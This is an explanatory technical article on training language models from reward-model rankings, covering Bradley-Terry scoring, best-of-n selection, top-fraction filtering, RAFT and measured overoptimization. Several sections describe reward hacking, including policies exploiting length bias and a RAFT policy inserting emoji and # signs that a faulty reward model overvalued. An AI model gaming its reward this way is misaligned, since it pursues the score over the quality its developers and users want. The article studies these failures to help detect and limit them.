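# Training language models on reward-model rankings alone: ranking losses and top-fraction filtering

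## What a reward model's ordering contains and what its scores add

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn a language model that only continues text into one whose answers people like. It has three stages. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to raise the probability of responses that people have written or approved. Second, people compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the better ones, and developers train another network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Third, developers train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples responses, scores them and updates the policy in small steps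 whose direction and strength depend on the size of the scores.

Several simpler methods ignore the size of the scores and keep only their order. They sample a few responses to each prompt, rank them by score, and then fine-tune on the top-ranked responses, fit a loss to the whole ranking, or convert the ranks into weights for reinforcement learning. The gains and losses from ignoring size depend on what information the reward model's training puts into its scores.

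### Training on pairs

Nearly all reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating competitors from the results of paired contests. For a prompt x, two responses a and b, and scores r(x, a) and r(x, b), it sets the probability that a person prefers a at

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If w is the response the person chose and l the one they passed over, the loss is

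loss = − average over all pairs of log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)).

A pair adds about 0.05 to the summed loss when the chosen response scores 3 higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 when it scores 3 lower, so most of the loss comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

Annotators often rank more than two responses at once, but the loss still works on pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs, from 6 to 36 of them. The resulting reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose rankings they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. Both figures are close to the 72.6 percent rate at which the labelers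 agreed with each other.

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Suppose somebody adds to every score a quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Then

[r(x, w) + c(x)] − [r(x, l) + c(x)] = r(x, w) − r(x, l),

and the loss stays exactly where it was, for any choice of c. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, put the same fact in their own terms: pairwise data identify reward differences and nothing else. The InstructGPT developers made use of this freedom when they shifted all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. But the freedom goes further than one common shift, since every prompt can have its own. If a recipe scores 2 and a poem written for another prompt scores 5, no comparison in the training data supports the conclusion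 that the poem is the better piece of work.

Scores from real models nevertheless carry some information across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled the responses to 378 prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores and checked the kept set against human helpfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which changes no ranking within a prompt. For all six main reward models, the kept set got worse, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest losses came from models trained only on pairs, so these models had learned something about prompts that their training loss did not require. It is less clear how useful this information is, because a preliminary test that fine-tuned models on the two kinds of selection found no difference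 in the result.

### The size of a score gap

Within a single prompt, the arguments for using only the order of scores and for also using their size are more evenly matched. The argument for order is that reward models are trained on choices between responses, so the data most directly support which response scores higher. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) build a theory on this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks responses as the true reward would, and they argue that this is enough for picking good responses, because any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same ones. The Bradley-Terry loss is meant to get both the order and the probabilities right, which they describe as a potentially harder problem.

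With enough data, a Bradley-Terry reward model recovers true score differences, but the bound on its error contains a division by p(1 − p), where p is a probability between the true preference probability and the estimated one. The factor 1/(p(1 − p)) rises from 4 at even odds to about 100 when p is 99 percent. Large score differences are therefore the least certain, since a response that wins 99 times in 100 and one that wins 999 times in 1,000 look almost the same in a finite set of comparisons.

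Under Bradley-Terry, however, the gap between two scores is the log odds that the first response is preferred to the second. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI paper whose method InstructGPT followed, trained its reward model to predict these log odds. A gap of 0.2 means that 55 people in 100 would choose the first response, and a gap of 3 means that 95 would. A ranking records both as "first above second" and loses the difference in confidence.

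The spacing of the scores also affects how fast a policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO, is very slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, however accurate the ranking. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer. Training can therefore be slower with a reward model that orders every pair correctly than with one that gets many pairs wrong. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with widely spread scores sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. This result applies directly to score-based training and is only indirectly an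 argument against ranks. A rank-based method sets its own spacing, so first and last place are equally far apart whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. This avoids the slowdown, but it also means the method pushes the policy just as hard on prompts where the responses hardly differ.

It is also doubtful that the gaps measure what a developer wants them to. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two corrections, one that removes a spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody prefers the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements the same large gap. The gap reflects how sure one can be of the preference, not how much the improvement matters. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, so nobody observes the preference frequency that the gap should match, and the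 model has to infer it from other pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum tested this by asking five labelers how much they would pay to move from one response to the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The stated amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than Bradley-Terry implies, and a model trained on them predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage was built in, because the first model was trained on the same quantity it had to predict. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, if choices captured strength of preference well, the difference should have been small. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method using only comparisons can always find the model a developer would like best, because comparisons do not reveal how to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. The theorem also covers ordinary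 RLHF, because its scores are learned from comparisons, and keeping the size of those scores does not restore information that the annotators never gave.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model depends on which responses the developers sampled for comparison. Part of a score gap may then reflect the sampling rather than the two responses.

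Scores are miscalibrated when their differences don't match how often people prefer one response to the other. Given these arguments, some miscalibration is probably normal. Whether it does harm depends on the training method.

### Rank-only methods and overoptimization

A method is rank-only if its policy update stays the same when the scores change but keep their order within each prompt. The simplest example is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO is not rank-only. In RLHF, it usually maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy, so doubling every score has the same effect on the best achievable policy as halving the penalty.

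The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, taken over responses the policy produces and measured in nats. According to the summarization paper, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

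The second reason matters because training pushes the policy toward high scores even where the reward model is wrong. The score being optimized is the proxy reward. Researchers check it against a more trusted judgment, the gold reward, which may come from people or from a larger reward model standing in for them. Overoptimization occurs when proxy reward rises while gold reward stalls or falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved under mild optimization but worsened with further optimization, even though the reward model predicted improvement. Eventually, its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

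*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) later measured the effect, using a large reward model in place of a human judge, and found it under both best-of-n and PPO. So discarding the size of the scores does not by itself prevent overoptimization, because of the kinds of error that scores contain.

### Three kinds of error, on one prompt

In an invented example, a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of leap years and gets four responses. A is correct and clear, B is correct but omits a detail, C is correct but clumsy, and D runs to eight paragraphs and gets the rule wrong. Scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0 would match people's preferences exactly. The other rows of the table show these scores distorted in different ways.

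| Scores | A | B | C | D | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | A, B, C, D |
| Stretched (e to the power of the score) | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | A, B, C, D |
| Shifted by a prompt offset of 5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | A, B, C, D |
| With random noise | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.8 | A, C, B, D |
| With a bias towards length | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.5 | D, A, B, C |

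**Monotone distortion.** A monotone distortion changes the scores but keeps their order, as in the stretched row. The implied chance that people prefer A to B rises from 73 to 99 percent, which is badly miscalibrated, but a rank-only method behaves as it would with accurate scores. A method that uses the size of the scores may behave differently. For example, one common rule raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average and lowers the rest. With the accurate scores, the average is 0.7 and the rule raises B's probability, but stretching moves the average to 3.2, above B's score, so the rule lowers it.

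A ranking within the prompt also omits any offset, meaning the same amount added to all four scores. An offset does not change which policy is best under PPO, because it raises the expected score of every possible policy equally. It can change the selection when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall. An offset of 5 could then rank all four leap-year answers, including D, above good answers to other questions. This pooled selection also uses order, but it is not rank-only in the sense defined above.

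Gao and colleagues had a similar distortion in their labels. Their artificial judge always picked the response it scored higher, even when the two were almost level, so the labels overstated every preference. They corrected the scale of the scores afterwards and noted that the correction could not affect best-of-n. They also expected little effect on PPO, because their optimizer adjusts for the overall scale of the loss and most of their runs had no KL penalty to weigh against the scores. Neither condition would help against an uneven stretch like the one in the table.

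**Random noise.** Noise moves each score up or down regardless of what the response contains. If every score in the example receives independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, B and C swap places about 39 percent of the time, A and B about 8 percent, and C and D about 0.5 percent. Noise therefore rarely changes the order of widely spaced pairs, but it makes the order of close pairs nearly random. Ranking can make the effect on close pairs worse, because it puts the higher scorer a full place ahead, while a method that uses the size of the score gap would treat B and C almost alike whichever scored higher. Noise affects best-of-n less because only the top place needs to be right. A loses that place in about 11 percent of draws, nearly always to B or C.

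Some of the noise comes from human labels, which are also least accurate when the two responses are close in quality. Sun and colleagues consider a case in which both responses come from the same model and their quality follows a bell curve. At one level of annotator skill and response variety, people label about 67 percent of pairs correctly. Reaching 84 percent requires a tenfold increase in the parameter that combines skill and variety.

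**Systematic ordering errors.** A reward model makes an ordering error when it scores the worse of two responses higher. Noise causes these errors at random, while systematic errors recur whenever a response has a feature that the reward model overvalues. In the last row of the table, that feature is length, and D ranks first. Best-of-four now keeps D, the only wrong answer, and fine-tuning on it teaches the policy to write more like it. Using only the ranking limits the damage in one respect, because even a score of 300 would only put D first. But first place is enough for best-of-four to select D, and drawing more samples does not help, because a larger group is more likely to include a long response.

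Reward models can be biased toward longer text. When labelers improved summaries by making them shorter, the larger reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* scored the improved version higher 62.6 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues explain that this bias can arise when longer answers are better throughout the training data. The reward model learns that longer is always better, and optimization then pushes the policy to lengths where that is no longer true.

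They also give a reason to attribute the worst of overoptimization to errors of this sort. Suppose the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in proxy reward from selection would then be a real gain in gold reward, and gold reward would keep rising as long as the proxy did. In their experiments, gold reward rose and then fell. Noise with a different distribution could in principle produce such a fall, but they thought the main cause was the reward model's failure on responses unlike those it had trained on, where even the order of its scores is wrong.

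## Best-of-n selection: how far a rank-only rule moves a model, and when it overoptimizes

Best-of-n selection is the easiest rank-only method to analyse because it involves no training. The responses it keeps from the reference policy's samples form a new distribution. Simple algebra gives the shape of this distribution, how often its responses outrank ordinary samples, and how far it lies from the reference policy. The algebra is the same for a good reward model and a bad one, but whether the kept responses are any better depends on the errors at the top of the ranking.

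### The distribution of the winning response

For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a fresh sample from the reference policy, for the same prompt, scores no higher than y. This is y's score quantile: 0.5 for a response with the median score, 0.99 for one at the edge of the top hundredth. If scores never tie, y wins when one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws can be the winner, and the others all score lower with probability F(y)^(n−1), so the density of the winning response is

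π_n(y) = n × F(y)^(n−1) × π_ref(y),

where π_ref is the density under the reference policy. With n = 8, a response with the median score becomes 16 times rarer, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times more common, and one at the very top becomes almost 8 times more common.

This formula depends on the score only through its quantile, which monotone distortions and prompt offsets leave unchanged. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the matching formula for a finite set of possible responses, and it has the same property.

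The formula also limits how much best-of-n can raise the probability of any answer, because the factor n × F(y)^(n−1) never exceeds n. If the reference policy gives a kind of defective answer once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-8 gives it at most 8 times in 1,000, however high the reward model scores it. PPO has no such limit, and given enough steps it can make a one-in-a-thousand answer the policy's usual one.

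The win rate is the probability that the selected response scores higher than a single fresh sample from the reference policy. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh sample has it with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). The reward model itself assigns these scores, and one that assigned them at random would give the same win rate, so the win rate measures how strongly the rule selects and is not evidence of quality.

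For the KL divergence, take the log of the ratio between the two densities, which is log n + (n − 1) log F(y), and average it over winning responses. The average of log F(y) among winners is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL therefore grows very slowly with the number of samples. Going from 8 samples to 1,000 takes 125 times as much compute and raises the KL from 1.2 to 5.9 nats.

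Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though much of the earlier literature treated it as exact. The bound can be far too high when the policy has few plausible outputs. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one scoring higher. At most, selection can always return the better answer, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference, while the formula keeps growing with n. The win rate stops at 75 percent, because the reference policy also gives the better answer half the time and ties. The formula is similarly loose for real prompts with one short answer, such as a question about the capital of France, already at about 20 samples. For long, open-ended responses, where the same text almost never comes up twice, it is close to the true value.

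### Keeping the top fraction instead

Top-fraction filtering keeps every sample above a cut-off. If it keeps a fraction a of the reference policy's responses to a prompt, each kept response becomes 1/a times as likely as before. The log ratio of the new probability to the old is log(1/a) for every kept response, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is also log(1/a). The kept responses' reward quantiles are spread evenly between 1 − a and 1, so their average win rate against the reference policy is 1 − a/2.

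| n | Best-of-n: win rate | Best-of-n: KL (nats) | Top 1/n: win rate | Top 1/n: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 75.0% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 87.5% | 1.39 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 93.8% | 2.08 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 99.2% | 4.16 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 99.95% | 6.91 |

Keeping the top eighth of a model's whole response distribution moves the model considerably further than best-of-8 does. In about 34 percent of rounds, none of the eight samples falls in that top eighth, and best-of-8 then selects a lower-ranked response that a fixed cut-off would reject. If a developer draws only eight responses per prompt, keeping the top eighth of them is the same as best-of-8, so the figure of 2.08 nats for top-eighth filtering applies only when the pool for each prompt is large.

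At equal KL, best-of-n has the higher win rate. A cut-off with the same KL as best-of-8, 1.20 nats, keeps the top 30 percent of responses and wins 85 percent of the time, against 89 percent for best-of-8. Beirami and colleagues also found this advantage in their examples, where best-of-n came close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL. However, a cut-off yields more reward for a given number of samples, since sampling until a response lands in the top eighth takes eight attempts on average, the same number that best-of-8 uses. These figures describe the responses selected in one round. If a developer fine-tunes on them and selects again, the second round starts from a policy that already differs from the original.

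### The 2022 measurements

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of when the selected responses stop improving as n grows. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward.

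Two short formulas fitted the results. With d for the square root of the KL, and gold reward measured from its starting level,

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d).

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces it. Each method has its own values of α and β. The group chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

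The best-of-n curve peaks at distance d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently, returning to its starting level at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

With larger reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and after more optimization. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so the peak for one size could be predicted from other sizes. More comparison data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. No simple formula described the effect of data size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still identifies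 this as a gap. With a larger policy of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward started higher and gained less from selection, but it peaked at nearly the same KL.

One prompt from these experiments asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and the 12-million-parameter proxy ranked the answers. The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The pothole's score also shows that the gold model, itself a neural network, could score answers oddly.

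### Comparing best-of-n with PPO

At equal KL, best-of-n had both gained more and lost more than PPO, but KL is a poor basis for concluding that best-of-n is more efficient or that PPO is safer. Best-of-n searches among the reference policy's own responses, and its KL grows roughly with log n. PPO changes the policy a little at each step, starting from where the last step left it, and without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement is unrelated to the reward. For example, a policy might drift towards different but equally good phrasing, which adds KL without changing the proxy or gold score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

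The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead. PPO began with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, but reached a higher gold peak. So in the one fair comparison, ignoring the size of the scores gave best-of-n no visible protection against overoptimization. This is weak evidence about rank-only methods in general, because PPO and best-of-n differ in many other ways and the known distortion in these scores probably mattered little to PPO. The result is consistent with most of the damage coming from ordering errors, which affect both methods.

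In these runs, PPO's KL penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL but not the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depends on the training settings. The decline also occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs.

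### Adding an error to the quality

In the earlier case of independent bell-curve noise as large as the variation in quality, half of any gain in score was real. A comparison with error-free selection shows what the noise costs. Give quality and noise a standard deviation of 1 each, so that the score has one of √2. Write m for the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.42 for n = 8. The winner's average score is √2 × m, so its average quality is

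√2 × m / 2 = m/√2 ≈ 0.71 m.

Error-free selection would raise quality by m, so noise of this size reduces the gain in quality by 29 percent at every n. With eight samples, the score rises by 2.01 and quality by 1.01, whereas error-free selection would raise quality by 1.42. A developer would need about 28 samples with noisy scores to match that 1.42.

Quality still rises with n, but only because extreme errors are very rare on a bell curve. In a second invented case, 999 in 1,000 responses get a score equal to their quality. The remaining one triggers a fault in the reward model and gets an enormous score unrelated to its quality. If no misscored response is among the n samples, best-of-n returns the best of them. Otherwise it returns a misscored response, which is of average quality.

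| n | Chance that a faulty response wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

As the number of samples grows, quality rises, peaks at somewhat more than 100, and then falls back to that of a random response, while the proxy reward keeps rising. As with answer D in the leap-year example, a response with a faulty score is selected if it ranks first, however large the score is.

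Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. When a score is the sum of a heavy-tailed error and a quality with thinner tails, a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error and an ordinary quality. The paper analyzes keeping every response that scores above a threshold, which is top-fraction filtering. If error is independent of quality and the tails meet slightly stronger conditions, the average quality of the kept responses returns to the average of all responses as the threshold rises without limit. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept responses instead grows without bound.

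They also show that a KL penalty does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors, where a rank-only method does have an advantage. For example, a policy can answer exactly as before except that one response in a million scores ten million. This raises the average score by 10 with almost no KL, but quality does not change. A method that averages scores favors this policy. Best-of-n with a moderate n cannot reach it, because only the ranking matters and a score of ten million just wins the one round in which it appears. The rare response becomes a problem for best-of-n only once n is large enough that it appears regularly among the samples.

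Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha, are heavy-tailed. On 16,000 texts sampled from the chat model Llama 7B, Starling's scores were fairly close to normally distributed. On random token strings, the smaller model's scores looked normal, but the results for Starling were less clear. The group also searched for token sequences with extreme scores under Starling and found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best sequence 1 percent of the time would gain 0.026 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13 nats.

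This evidence suggests light tails, but the theorem for light tails also requires the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this condition seems to fail in practice. When it fails, the highest-scoring responses can be mostly bad. For example, suppose half of all responses are good, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and half are bad, with scores averaging 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and all errors are normally distributed. The good response outscores the bad one in 67 percent of mixed pairs, and a response that scores 2 is good with probability 67 percent. But a response that scores 4 is good with probability only 14 percent, and one that scores 6 is almost certainly bad, because the bad responses' scores vary more. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that errors of this kind can make best-of-n worse than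 random choice.

### Coverage and the limits of selection

Selection can fail even when the reward model's average error is small, if the errors are concentrated among the responses that selection favors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this using the reward model's average squared error over the reference policy's responses, ε², and the reference policy's coverage of a better target policy, C. To compute C, take how many times more likely each response is under the target than under the reference, and average this ratio over responses drawn from the target. C is lower when the reference policy already produces the target's responses often. If the target picks evenly among the best 1 percent of the reference policy's responses, C is 100.

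They prove that for any selection method there are cases in which it falls short of the target by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²),

no matter how many samples it draws. With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.125. The cause is easy to see in an example. A reward model that is perfect on 99 percent of responses and off by 0.5 on the best 1 percent also has a typical error of 0.05. On average it looks excellent, and it is useless for finding the best responses.

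Best-of-n can match this limit, but only if no response is vastly more likely under the target than under the reference and the developer picks the right n, since performance gets worse beyond a critical n. If coverage is good only on average, best-of-n falls short of what other methods can do. The guarantee is also stricter than best-of-n needs, because ε² measures errors in the scores themselves, while best-of-n uses only their order. An order-preserving change to the scores can make ε² much larger without changing any selection, so one may use the smallest ε² that any such change achieves, which is the part that comes from wrong order.

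The same group proposed InferenceTimePessimism, a method whose performance does not decline as n grows. It draws many samples, then accepts or rejects them so that the result maximizes the score minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which increases much more than KL does when a response's probability rises sharply. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with a reward model from OpenAssistant, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off. The method is not rank-only, because the size of the scores determines how much straying is worth the penalty.

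### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies the correction to single responses. It penalizes unfamiliar responses, on the premise that reward models go wrong on responses unlike those in their training data. The method trains a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, so a large prediction error means a response is probably unusual. It then subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and keeps the response with the highest result.

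They sampled up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored them with an OpenAssistant reward model and counted correct answers. Each cell gives the percentage correct at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
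| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. It also helped on the harder maths problems of MATH-500 and the mixed reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, although the small network had trained only on GSM8K. The rule in the last row, which ignores the reward model's score and keeps the most ordinary-looking response, worked best on two of the three sets. For BigBench-Hard in particular, these results are mostly evidence that this reward model ranked responses in the wrong order, and any rule that relied on it less would have looked good.

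Accuracy also depends on the penalty's weight. On GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy was 71.2 percent without the penalty, 72.5 percent with a weight of 0.2, and 81.0 percent with a weight of 0.8. Because the weight sets how much score offsets a given amount of unfamiliarity, stretching the scores would change the selection. Like InferenceTimePessimism, this method gains some protection from ordering errors by becoming sensitive to score size again. Yu and colleagues also prove that it outperforms best-of-n by a margin that grows with n, but only in a simplified setting with linear rewards.

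### Finding the point of decline

Gui and colleagues keep the rank-only rule and ask which values of n are safe. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at score quantile u. The average quality of the best of n is then the average of Q(u) weighted by n × u^(n−1), the same weight as in the formula for the winning response. At n = 64, about half of that weight lies above the 99th percentile. If Q never falls as u rises, increasing n never lowers the average quality of the selected response. If Q rises and then falls, so does that average as n grows, and its curve can't have more turning points than Q. A defect in the top-scoring thousandth of responses has little effect on the average until n approaches 1,000, so a curve that still rises at n = 32 is little evidence of how it will behave at n = 1,000.

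They distinguish three outcomes as n grows, assuming that true quality has an upper limit and errors are independent. With bell-curve errors, quality approaches the maximum. With errors from the Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of all responses. Simulations with up to 512 samples agreed, except that quality was still rising at 512 in some heavy-tailed cases because the decline starts at larger n.

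Real reward models did better than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ranked the answers with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none of the eight curves of accuracy against n, one for each reward model and benchmark, had a statistically clear decline. When one of the four, Tulu-3 8B, was given only the answers, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. The missing question may not be the cause, since hiding the question in a way that kept the usual chat format produced no clear decline.

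These results seem to conflict with the 8-point fall that Yu and colleagues found on GSM8K. The most likely explanation is the size of the reward models. Yu and colleagues used small ones, including two Skywork models of about 1 billion parameters or less, with which performance also rose and then fell. The two reward models that Gui and colleagues describe in most detail have 4 and 8 billion parameters. This explanation would fit the effect of size in the 2022 experiments, although the two groups also sampled from different language models.

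A wider test used PPE, a public 2024 dataset covering five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt checked for correctness. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top-ranked eighth of responses was less accurate than average, and all six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. On these problems, accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 points at n = 32. With three other models, accuracy fell from n = 2 on, by 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for the much larger Nemotron-340B, so picking a program at random would have been more accurate.

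Such failures can be detected. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to spot a bad top eighth and choose a maximum n, and the other half to test the choice. On the six bad combinations, the cap gained 9.2 points over best-of-32. Over all 65 it gained 0.85 points, because most needed no cap. A softer rule that picks randomly among high ranks did about as well. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help nearly as well as the top-eighth check did, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the top scores, which can be measured without correct answers, had an AUC of only 0.36. The scores alone therefore give no usable warning, and a developer has to check some of a reward model's top-ranked responses to know whether they are trustworthy.

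## RAFT and rejection sampling: fine-tuning on the top-ranked responses

Best-of-n selection takes a lot of computation to run, because a chatbot that uses best-of-32 has to write and score 32 answers for every one it shows. Fine-tuning the model on the selected answers moves that computation into training, and afterwards the model needs to write only one answer. Developers call this rejection sampling fine-tuning, or RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), the name Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) gave their version in *RAFT*.

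One round of RAFT has three steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts (2,048 in the main experiment) and sample K responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score the responses with the reward model and keep the highest-scored one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current policy on the kept responses with the ordinary SFT loss, which is minus the sum of log π(y|x) over all kept pairs of prompt x and response y.

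The next round starts from the updated policy with a new batch of prompts, and training stops when the average reward no longer rises.

RAFT is rank-only because it uses the scores only to select the best of the K responses to each prompt. Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from every score because PPO trains more stably when rewards start near zero, but this made no difference to RAFT. The method also gives every selected response the same weight, however small its lead over the others. If all K responses to a prompt are bad, the policy still trains on the least bad one.

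The three steps run separately, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. PPO usually needs four: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic that estimates expected reward. The separation also lets developers inspect the kept responses before training on them. In an early version of the experiment, the reward model scored responses containing emoji and the # sign too highly, and the policy soon began putting both in random places. The researchers noticed because the kept responses had become much less diverse, and they fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected samples. Using only rankings didn't prevent the problem, because the reward model had ranked the responses incorrectly, but separating selection from training made the error easier to catch.

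RAFT can also include a KL penalty. Before ranking, the developer subtracts β × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from each score, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This variant no longer relies on the reward model's rankings alone, since the scale of its scores can change which response ranks highest.

### Ranking across prompts and filtering by threshold

Dong and colleagues also describe a global version of RAFT, which samples one response to each of many prompts, ranks all the responses together and keeps the top 1/K. They consider it more sample-efficient but mainly rank responses to each prompt separately, because the reward model was trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

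Suppose each prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer keeps one response in eight. Best-of-8 within each prompt selects responses that score, on average, 1.42 above their prompt's average. If all prompts have the same average, global ranking raises this to 1.65 because it can skip prompts whose responses turned out poorly. But if the prompt averages vary with a standard deviation of 2, the globally selected responses score only 0.74 above their own prompts' averages, because the ranking mostly selects high-scoring prompts rather than good responses within each prompt. The two methods break even when the prompt averages have a standard deviation of about 0.58. This calculation gives no credit for differences between prompt averages. That may undervalue them, since pooled selection in *Poolwise* found better-rated responses when it kept those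 differences.

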